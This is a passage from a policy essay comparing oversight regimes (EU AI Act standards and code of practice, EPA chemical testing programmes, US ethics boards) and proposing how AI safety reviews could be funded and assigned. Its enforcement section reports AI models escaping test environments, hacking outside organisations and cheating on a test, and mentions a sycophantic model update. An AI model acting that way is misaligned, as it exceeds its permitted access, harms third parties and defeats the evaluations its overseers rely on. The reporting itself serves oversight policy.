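| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

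Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. The search could find only people who mention the committee online, and consultants probably have more reason to do that than civil servants. But in January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to the campaigners that industry still had a majority.

A year later the European Commission told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. This may conflict less than it seems to with Corporate Europe Observatory's count. If the 24 consultants in that sample had called themselves independent, companies would have made up only 38% of it. Which side has the majority therefore depends on how one classifies consultants, who may be working for clients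 they don't have to name.

Headcounts also don't show whether members are coordinating. A company with offices in several countries can pay to join each country's standards body and place people in several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have "the same line manager". Seven such people may contribute only one point of view, a problem similar to that of the hundred reviewers who moved in groups of ten.

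Employers pay for most company experts. The EU pays for some other experts through grants to four organisations. The grants average €1.37 million a year for the organisation representing consumers, €833,000 for the environment, €366,000 for trade unions and €1.65 million for small businesses. They cover standards on every subject, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money supports work on AI.

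The funding has paid for more than attendance. The small-business organisation runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. The environmental organisation seems only to monitor the work. This may be a reasonable choice, because the Commission's request concentrates on subjects such as human oversight, accuracy and quality management. The committee's scope could explain the organisation's absence from technical discussions, in which case its absence did not cause any lack of attention to energy use.

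### Delays, and a smaller group to end them

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and structure, how they fitted together and how detailed their requirements were. In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to complex subject matter, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees.

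Wider participation can slow the drafting of standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards could be available by the last quarter of 2026. Choosing people who already know the texts is efficient, but it favours those whose employers could afford to send them from the start over experts from poorly funded groups who had missed earlier meetings.

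As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any of the standards requested for the AI Act. By early December, CEN and CENELEC had less than a month left to meet their target and did not appear to have announced a complete set. After publication, the Commission must still review each standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards support. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main group of high-risk systems has 16 more months to comply, until 2 December 2027, and another group has until August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives Brussels more time and does not fix the Act's excessive demands. For people worried about high-risk systems, the delay leaves a gap because companies can keep selling them without meeting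 the postponed requirements.

### Whether absent groups meant absent risks

American rule-making offers the best evidence that whether an issue gets addressed can depend on who comments. In the concluding chapter of Judge-Lord's study, agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice, meaning how a policy's burdens fall on different communities, when commenters had raised it or when the rule drew many comments. When the draft already covered environmental justice, more comments were associated with a lower chance of change. However, commenters may raise the subject mostly on rules where it is hard to avoid, and an agency can add a discussion without changing the rule.

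The most obvious candidate for a coverage gap in the EU code is fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters left these off the code's fixed list of risks because they believed general-purpose models have too many uses for the developer to foresee, so the companies that build particular applications should be responsible. Civil society groups called this a downgrading. The final code kept rights off the fixed list but requires developers to look for other systemic risks.

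These groups took part, objected and won a partial concession, so absence can't explain why rights stayed off the list. Unequal access might explain it, but the drafters' argument about responsibility is also plausible, and a drafter could have accepted it without being lobbied.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* uses lobbying papers, including one from Meta on the second draft, to support its claim that companies weakened the code. A lobbying paper is good evidence of what a company wanted. Showing that the company's access mattered would also require evidence that the drafters made the change because of the company and would not have made it anyway. The American government was also pressing for looser rules, which makes the companies' influence harder to isolate. The public evidence on the code shows that access was unequal, but it doesn't identify a risk that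 the drafters dropped because the people who cared about it weren't there.

The clearest decision about content in JTC 21 went against what many large companies wanted. The committee's chair told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies prefer European standards to stay close to international ones. But the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act rest on fundamentally different ideas of risk. Officials with the power to refuse a standard thus offset at least some of the imbalance in who attends.

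That safeguard is limited because the Commission checks whether a standard satisfies the law, and several versions of the same requirement may do so. If the law calls for "appropriate" testing for bias, a weak test and a demanding one might both pass, and whoever attends the meeting chooses between them.

Outsiders can't check how often this happens. JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or membership, as the European Ombudsman noted in April 2026, and participants aren't allowed to reveal who else attended. The Commission resists applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to the ban, but publishing each expert's employer or client wouldn't exclude anyone.

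On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). The most useful record would show each requested change, who asked for it, who paid that person and whether the committee accepted it. Researchers could then compare what happened to similar requests from companies and civil society, and see which parts of a draft nobody asked to change.

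## Chemical testing and research ethics: review required by law

Outsiders can't see which parts of a European AI standard nobody examined. For industrial chemicals, by contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of gaps in testing, asked companies to fill them voluntarily, and could legally order tests to fill any that remained. American research ethics committees depend less on goodwill because, although their members are often unpaid, the law forbids researchers to begin many studies until a committee has approved the plan.

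### The High Production Volume Challenge

A chemical counts as high production volume if companies make or import at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of it in the United States each year. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, from November 2004, describes a 1998 study in which 43% of these chemicals had no public data on basic toxicity. Only 7% had data on all six basic topics: short-term poisoning, repeated doses, reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment.

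EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge that October with two industry associations and the campaign group Environmental Defense. The programme asked manufacturers and importers to sponsor 2,782 chemicals drawn from companies' 1990 production reports. A sponsor summarised the existing data, published a plan for filling the gaps, waited 120 days for comments and then submitted a finished data set. Companies could also take part through a parallel international programme.

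EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2011) gives the fullest count. Of the 2,782 chemicals, companies sponsored 1,858, EPA removed 416 (some were polymers or inorganic, for example), and 508 had no sponsor and were called "orphans" by EPA. Elsewhere, EPA says that companies sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals. Denison's *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007) reports that companies also sponsored 373 chemicals that weren't on the original list, which helps explain the difference.

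### Why some chemicals had no sponsor

By 2011, companies were making or importing 405 of the 508 orphans in amounts below a million pounds a year, and EPA stopped pursuing them. About four-fifths of the gap closed this way, without any required testing. But a chemical doesn't become harmless when annual production falls from 1.1 million pounds to 900,000. Production can also rise. Denison, a scientist at Environmental Defense, counted 574 chemicals that had passed the threshold since the programme began and that no existing programme covered. Companies had agreed to sponsor only 231 of them.

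That left 103 orphans still in heavy use. In *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004), Environmental Defense blamed companies for "shirking their responsibilities". Free riding is plausible where several companies sell the same chemical, because one company's data would serve them all. EPA's 2004 list of orphans includes oxalic acid, which 12 companies had reported making or importing in 1990. But only two of the 12 appear in the later production reports, so most may have left the market.

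Free riding is a poor explanation when a chemical has only one manufacturer. The same list includes three PFAS, or "forever chemicals", for which 3M was the only manufacturer that EPA could name without revealing confidential information. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would phase out this line of products, and a company has little reason to pay for tests on a product it is abandoning.

### What EPA had to prove before ordering tests

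The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA order companies to test a chemical, but EPA first had to make a case for each one. For the orphans, it had to show three things:

- Companies produced the chemical in substantial quantities, and either substantial amounts entered the environment or many people were exposed.
- The existing data were too thin to determine or predict its effects.
- Testing was necessary to fill the gap.

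EPA generally treated a million pounds a year as substantial production. Substantial exposure meant at least 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public. Denison calls this a "Catch 22" because EPA needed information about a chemical before it could demand more. With the exposure route, EPA didn't have to show that the chemical might be toxic, but it often didn't know how many people were exposed. In 2006 it therefore had to issue a separate rule to collect production and exposure figures for about 200 orphan chemicals. Each test rule also needed public comment, an economic analysis and White House approval.

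EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006) was the first test rule to result. EPA's *Second Group of Chemicals* proposal (2008) led to a final rule in January 2011. A third proposal, in February 2010, led to EPA's *Third Group of Chemicals* rule (2011). The table compares the three rules' progress with EPA's 2004 timetable.

| Test rule | Target for final rule | Proposed | Final | Chemicals |
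|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | June 2005 | December 2000 | March 2006 | 37 proposed, 17 in final rule |
| Second | September 2006 | July 2008 | January 2011 | 19 proposed |
| Third | August 2007 | February 2010 | October 2011 | 15 in final rule |

The first rule shrank from 37 chemicals to 16 because 13 gained sponsors after EPA proposed it, seven fell below the production threshold, and EPA later dropped one more. The proposal may have prompted almost as much testing as the final rule required, although some of those sponsors might have come forward anyway. The threat of a rule works only while companies believe EPA will issue one. By July 2007 EPA had issued binding rules for just 16 chemicals, and Denison counted 265 orphans at the time.

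In October 2011, 13 years after the launch, EPA had either ordered tests or received adequate data for 63 of the 103 orphan chemicals in heavy use. It proposed a fourth rule for the other 40 and for five chemicals whose sponsors had withdrawn. The rule would require tests for only 23 of these 45. For the other 22, companies would have to notify EPA before using the chemical in a consumer product or in a way likely to expose 1,000 or more workers at one company.

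### How thorough the volunteers were

Sponsoring a chemical only meant promising to supply data on it. Sponsors were supposed to finish by the end of 2004, but by July 2007 they had submitted final data for only 51% of the 1,899 chemicals that Denison counted as sponsored by industry. They had not submitted even a first summary for 20%.

Sponsors also proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required items. For the rest, they relied on existing studies or estimates, often grouping similar chemicals and assuming that results for one applied to the others. EPA allowed this, and it saved money and laboratory animals. But Environmental Defense, EPA or both saw a need or possible need for more testing in 83% of the submissions they reviewed. One or both reviewers disputed the grouping in nearly half of the proposals that used one. Sponsors later revised many of these plans, and EPA had barely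 begun to check the final versions.

Environmental Defense graded the first submissions on a scale where 4 is the best. The average grade fell from 3.4 for those it reviewed in 2001 to 1.8 for those it reviewed in 2006. Its grading may have become stricter, and the companies with the best data may have submitted first. Even so, a count of sponsored chemicals would not have shown the decline.

Anyone could comment on a plan, but few did. By 2004 Environmental Defense had commented on 89% of the plans and two animal welfare groups on 62%, while all other outsiders had commented on fewer than 3%. The animal welfare groups mainly wanted less animal testing, so outside pressure for fuller data came almost entirely from one organisation, which sponsors didn't have to answer.

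The American Chemistry Council, an industry association that helped launch the programme, argued that "toxic ignorance" had never existed because companies already had the data. Denison rejects this and points to the many gaps that remained. EPA's figures partly support the industry, since 59% of the existing studies that sponsors submitted had never been public. For some chemicals, a company's toxicologists had already examined the risk, and the programme made their results public.

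The data also covered only six subjects. These were enough to decide which chemicals needed a closer look, but they didn't include effects on hormones or on the developing brain, so a chemical with a complete set of data could still be untested for either.

### The children's programme

EPA announced a smaller voluntary programme in December 2000 to find out what 23 chemicals might do to children. Companies that sponsored a chemical had to do more than under the Challenge. They had to assess exposure as well as toxicity, outside experts reviewed the results, and EPA could then ask for two further rounds of more detailed studies. Sponsors committed to one round at a time.

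EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) records what had happened to the 23 chemicals a decade later:

| Outcome | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No company volunteered | 3 |
| A sponsor volunteered but submitted nothing | 5 |
| The sponsor declined to do the further studies EPA requested | 7 |
| EPA never decided whether it needed more data | 2 |
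| EPA received enough data | 6 |

Some of these failures had reasonable explanations. Of the three chemicals without sponsors, one was a pesticide that fell under a different law, and companies no longer made the other two. Manufacturers were withdrawing three flame retardants from the market. The five sponsors who submitted nothing dropped out after EPA stopped paying for the expert reviews and expected them to pay instead.

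EPA was also slow, taking almost three years to decide what further data it needed on one flame retardant, and it had set no firm deadlines for itself or the sponsors. It had said it would consider ordering tests on chemicals without sponsors, but it never used that power in the programme. Even for the six chemicals with enough data, it had not assessed the risk to children.

The choice of chemicals was a further weakness. EPA picked chemicals that monitoring had already found in people's bodies, food, water or air, partly because it expected that having plenty of data would speed up the work. It left out phthalates, which manufacturers used in toys, because other agencies were already examining them. EPA expected to have those agencies' information within a year, but getting it took four. It also left out bisphenol A, then common in baby bottles, because the monitoring data EPA used did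 not include that chemical.

The Inspector General concluded that EPA had not shown it could protect children's health through a voluntary programme. That conclusion is fair for this programme, but poor management and a lack of deadlines would have damaged a compulsory one too. The seven refusals are better evidence against relying on volunteers, because those sponsors had completed the first round, which mostly meant compiling information, and dropped out when EPA asked for further studies.

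### The case for voluntary programmes

Speed is the strongest argument for the Challenge. In 1999, Environmental Defense Fund wrote in *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* that the commitments companies had already made equaled nearly 20 years of progress at the earlier pace. EPA compelled companies to test only about 200 chemicals in the 30 years after the 1976 law, while sponsors submitted final data on about 960 under the Challenge in less than nine years. The comparison overstates the Challenge's advantage because most of its data came from existing studies and estimates, but a regulator limited to test rules would have covered far fewer chemicals.

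Defenders also point to the cost of mandatory testing, which EPA estimated at an average of $237,000 per chemical under the first rule. At that price, testing all 1,858 sponsored chemicals would have cost about $440 million. Using existing studies avoided much of this expense, but a mandate can also allow for them. EPA's first rule ordered only the tests for which adequate data were missing. Most companies could also afford the tests. Spread over 15 years, the expense came to less than 1% of sales revenue for 12 of the 16 chemicals whose prices EPA knew.

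The test rules were slow largely because of the law behind them. Chemicals stayed on sale while EPA built its case, so delay cost the manufacturers nothing. The European Union's REACH law, in force since 2007, reversed this by requiring companies to register a chemical and supply safety data if they want to make or import a tonne or more of it a year. Congress strengthened the American law in 2016. EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, updated in April 2026, explains that EPA can now require tests by order as well as by rule. The agency had issued orders for more data on nine of the next 20 chemicals due for a full risk evaluation.

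The best approach for the original list would probably have been to ask for volunteers first, then require that any chemical still without data by a set date be tested or taken off the market. EPA had the list and the volunteers, but it couldn't enforce such a deadline.

### Which studies an ethics committee must review

In the United States, research ethics committees called institutional review boards check plans for studies on people. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It decides whether the risks are reasonable, whether the researchers have reduced them as far as they can, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. A study can't start without approval, so any delay holds up the researchers. They therefore bring their plans to the board themselves, and nobody has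 to search for unreviewed studies as EPA had to search for exposure figures.

Two main sets of federal rules require review. One covers most research on people that federal agencies carry out or fund. The other covers trials of drugs, medical devices and other products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, whoever pays for them. Many universities also send studies that neither set covers to a review board, and a few states, including Maryland, require review of more research than the federal rules do.

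Privately funded research that doesn't involve an FDA-regulated product can escape both sets of rules. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to see whether the change affected the emotions they expressed. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's board decided the work fell outside the university's review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The federal rules also exempt many surveys and interviews, and generally don't apply to data that can't be traced to a living person.

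Even when a study goes to a board, the rules tell the board not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces, such as effects on public policy. A board may therefore examine the danger to 40 volunteers in a laboratory and ignore what somebody could later do to millions of people with the results. There are good reasons for this rule, since boards have no special ability to predict such effects and could use the power to block unpopular research. But it leaves a gap that even a diligent board cannot close, and the risk goes unexamined unless someone else has the job of examining it.

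### Whether the boards review well

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the Department of Health and Human Services oversees about 2,300 boards in the United States but inspects few of them. One agency in the department aims to do three or four routine inspections a year, and even at four a year, visiting every board once would take about 575 years. The FDA, also part of the department, inspects boards too, but neither agency had worked out how many inspections were needed.

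The inspections check whether boards follow the law, but a board can keep complete records and still misjudge a dangerous trial. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, GAO also concluded that the two agencies had not assessed how effective boards are. GAO recommended that they look for ways to measure how well boards protect participants. PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics, reports that a federal advisory committee spent much of a meeting that March on this recommendation.

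Academic research has not filled this gap. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resources* recommends a 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady, which gathered the published studies of American boards. Those studies mostly described how boards work and how much they differ, including when several review the same research plan, and offered little evidence on whether boards make participants safer. The differences mean that at least some decisions depend on who reviews a plan, but they don't show which board was right.

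In a more direct test, described in *Human Subjects Research* (2009), GAO invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, then sent a trial plan to three independent boards. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but the result shows that a compulsory review can approve a trial that other reviewers consider too dangerous.

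The choice of reviewer also matters. Federal rules don't stop a company from taking a rejected plan to another board. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad plan, regardless of what the others decided, a company willing to try three boards would get approval about 70% of the time. Independent boards also charge for their reviews, which gives them a reason to please the companies that bring them work. JD Supra reports that GAO examined how two large for-profit boards had been consolidating the business. University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their universities benefit from research grants.

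Since 2020, most federally funded studies at multiple American sites have had to use a single ethics review board. This saves researchers from negotiating the wording of the same consent form with a dozen boards, and it prevents inconsistent decisions between them. But it also removes the other reviews, one of which might have caught a danger that the chosen board missed.

The agencies could get a better measure by using GAO's undercover method regularly. They could plant known flaws in invented research plans, send the same plans to a random sample of boards, and publish how often the boards noticed each flaw. Members would spend some of their unpaid time reviewing invented studies, and boards might learn to recognise the fakes. The results would measure how well boards spot problems in research plans, but not how often participants come to harm in the studies that boards approve.

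## Mandates, funding and assignment applied to AI safety review

An ethics board can still miss the danger in a study that the law requires it to examine. Paying reviewers and assigning them have their own weaknesses, as the earlier cases show.

| Stage | Mandate | Funding | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | Ethics boards see the studies the law covers; EPA's test rules took years | PHP's audit skipped less critical code | IETF security reviewers completed 82% of closed assignments |
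| Found | One of three boards approved GAO's dangerous fake trial | A paid PHP developer noticed a critical flaw | 19% of completed IETF security reviews raised issues |
| Resolved | A covered study can't start without approval | PHP's partly paid team left the flaw open for two years | IETF reviewers can't block a draft |

No remedy is strong at every stage, so AI review will probably need a combination. Parts of one already exist, mostly in Europe.

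### What European law requires

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

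Meta refused to sign the code because of "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The code defines the four risks that signatories must assess for every model in the group:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more damaging.
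- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Under the code, the developer tests the model for each risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after launch if the developer has sent a shorter one first. An ethics board decides whether a study may start, but under the code the developer itself decides whether to launch, and the AI Office checks that decision, possibly after the launch.

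A deliberate change to a model requires a new assessment if it seriously weakens the earlier case for safety. A repeat of the sycophantic GPT-4o update might not trigger this rule, because flattery with no strategic purpose doesn't clearly count as harmful manipulation.

The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each risk and give them enough access, information, computing power and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that a refusal doesn't hide a dangerous ability.

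A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must explain the failure to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every launch, but it can also leave a model with no independent review.

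After launch, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria, so a hobbyist with an ordinary account isn't protected.

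### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

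The European Commission prefers to start with informal talks and keep its formal powers for cases that talks don't settle. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

Two incidents from the summer gave the EU's AI Act enforcement team a difficult first case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

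Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

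By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents inside a laboratory. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

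Cyber offence and loss of control were already on the code's list when these incidents happened. Listing a risk does little good if the harm occurs during development, before the full assessment is due. The code calls for lighter tests throughout development and a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But if the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office may be unable to enforce those commitments during development.

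The regulator is also short of staff. Stan puts the responsible unit at 36 people, while the experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

### What the four risks leave out

When developers compile their own lists, they must consider other risks, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and sexual abuse images. But they have to assess one of these fully only if they conclude that it is systemic. To be systemic, a risk must, among other things, be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread widely. A developer could reasonably argue that discrimination is not systemic because much weaker models discriminate too.

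The code's examples don't include the working conditions of people who label training data, although this was the worst gap on the social-impact list. Reuel and colleagues want laws that require developers to disclose such information.

Disclosure to a regulator helps outsiders only if the regulator passes the information on. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's transparency chapter, which lets the AI Office see this documentation on request but only encourages companies to publish it. A volunteer who wants to compare two models' energy use may therefore not have the figures.

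AI agents create another gap. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk systems, to which most of the Act's duties apply. It describes an Anthropic agent that lost over $1,000 running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. That loss was small, but a similar agent could manage a company's purchasing without being classed as high-risk. National authorities and the AI Office also share responsibility for enforcement, so each may wait for the other to examine an agent built on a general-purpose model.

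### How American state laws compare

Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. California was among the first places to require some of these practices by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

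California doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could lawfully report that it uses none. An earlier bill would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

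California's list of risks is narrower than Europe's. It covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Manipulating voters would not qualify unless it led to harm on that scale.

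California's law explicitly covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's research exemption may leave uncovered. It also makes developers publish more than the EU does. The EU requires more testing, but much of the resulting evidence goes only to the regulator, so volunteers can't easily see what remains unexamined.

### Making the seller responsible

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices and puts the main duties on the company that sells the product, even if volunteers wrote part of the code. The seller must take care when choosing components, including open-source ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, deal with the problem in its own product and share any fix it writes. It must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

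Since September 2026, sellers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. People who contribute to open-source projects without selling them are exempt. Foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and don't face fines.

For curl, this could matter most on Windows, which nobody on its security team used in August 2026. Once the main duties begin, a company that sells Windows software containing curl can't just wait for the volunteers to fix a flaw. But the law doesn't require sellers to pay maintainers or help with triage, and the reports sellers must send will add to the volunteers' queue. The duty to share fixes is therefore more useful to curl than the duty to report flaws.

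AI law could copy part of this arrangement by requiring a company that builds a product on somebody else's model to test it for the intended use, report failures to the model's developer and share its tests. Such companies know their customers and languages. The Thai bank whose chatbot named shares, for example, was much better placed than the model's developer to test for investment advice in Thai. Some of the necessary cooperation already exists, because the EU code normally requires developers to answer these companies' requests for information within 14 days.

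A software company can patch its own copy of curl, but a company that rents access to a closed model can't retrain it. It can only add filters, switch models or stop selling the product. A small company also can't test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A duty on sellers would suit harms tied to a particular use, such as discrimination in hiring, while the model's developer should remain responsible for dangers common to every product built on it.

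### Who pays outside evaluators

Governments, philanthropists and developers all pay for outside evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. That year the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with AI safety, including work on each of the code's four risks and on wider social risks. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million.

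These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so adding them up would be misleading. They also leave out the free access to models and computing power that METR gets from developers. An evaluator that takes no fee may still worry about losing that access.

A developer that pays its evaluator directly can hire a more lenient one next time. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, were given randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

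These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much central payment achieved on its own. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to stop developers from both choosing and paying their evaluators, particularly when they could do so every year.

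There are three main ways to separate the developer from the payment:

- **A pooled fund** collects voluntary contributions, and an independent board decides how to spend them. It is quick to set up, but contributors can leave if they dislike the results.
- **A levy** is compulsory. The FDA already charges drug companies more than $4 million for most applications that include clinical data, whether or not it approves the drug. A levy can grow with the number of releases, but a regulator that relies on fees may feel pressure to work faster than it should.
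- **A public institute** can keep permanent staff and handle secret information, but ministers can narrow its work. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

A levy on developers looks like the best way to fund routine reviews, provided that the developers don't choose the reviewers. Public institutes are better suited to reviewing weapons and other subjects that require security clearance. Philanthropy could then concentrate on risks that neither the government nor the industry wants to examine.

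### How an assignment scheme could work

Someone has to run the scheme. In Europe this could be the AI Office, and elsewhere a nonprofit with the developers' agreement. The coordinator would have five tasks:

1. Publish a list of risks, let anyone propose additions, and revise it at least twice a year. Each item should be narrow enough to test, such as "agrees with a user's delusions in long conversations" instead of "reliability".
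2. Give each risk a named owner on the coordinator's staff, who makes sure that a review happens and signs the result.
3. Send each item to the next qualified reviewer who has no conflict of interest. Rotation should stay among people who know the subject, as in the Meta trial.
4. Pay a reviewer of last resort to take any item that nobody accepts or finishes.
5. Publish a record of which risks reviewers examined, in which version of the model and in which languages, and explain each omission.

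A standing register of qualified reviewers would make it harder for developers to use the EU code's exception for failing to find an evaluator, because a company would struggle to claim it had found nobody if the register listed available specialists.

Readers tend to notice results more than omissions. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed users of their dashboard, the users gave mixed answers about whether they understood where evidence was missing. The record should therefore list the unexamined risks first, in plain words, and leave out an overall grade, which would distract from them.

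### One model release, with numbers

Suppose the list has 24 risks, as many as the subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Six could cause extreme harm, so two specialists review each one for 160 hours apiece, which matches the EU code's 20 business days. One volunteer reviews each of the other 18 for 40 hours. The specialists, the owners and the reviewer of last resort all earn $150 an hour. All of these figures are assumptions.

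| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviews of six severe risks | 12 | 160 | 1,920 | Yes |
| Volunteer reviews of 18 other risks | 18 | 40 | 720 | No |
| Owners' supervision | 24 | 10 | 240 | Yes |

Suppose also that the specialists finish all their reviews, and that volunteers complete 82% of theirs, the same rate as the IETF's security team. About three volunteer reviews would then go undone. The reviewer of last resort would need about 130 hours to do them, bringing the paid work to 2,290 hours and the bill to about $344,000.

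Volunteers may well be less reliable with a 40-hour task than with reviewing an IETF draft. If they completed only half of their reviews, the reviewer of last resort would take on nine, but the total cost would rise by only about 10%. Severe risks account for most of the cost, so cutting the number of specialist reviews would save much more than finding more dependable volunteers.

The same 30 reviewers would leave far more gaps if they chose which risks to examine. If 90% of their choices went to a quarter of the 24 risks, as in the earlier coverage model, about 15 risks would go unexamined.

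Assigning reviewers would not close every gap. If the developer withheld its records on data-labelling labour and the energy used in training, reviewers could not properly examine either. The published record would list 22 risks as examined and two as unexamined, and name the missing records. A regulator could demand those records, and a customer could decide whether the omissions mattered.

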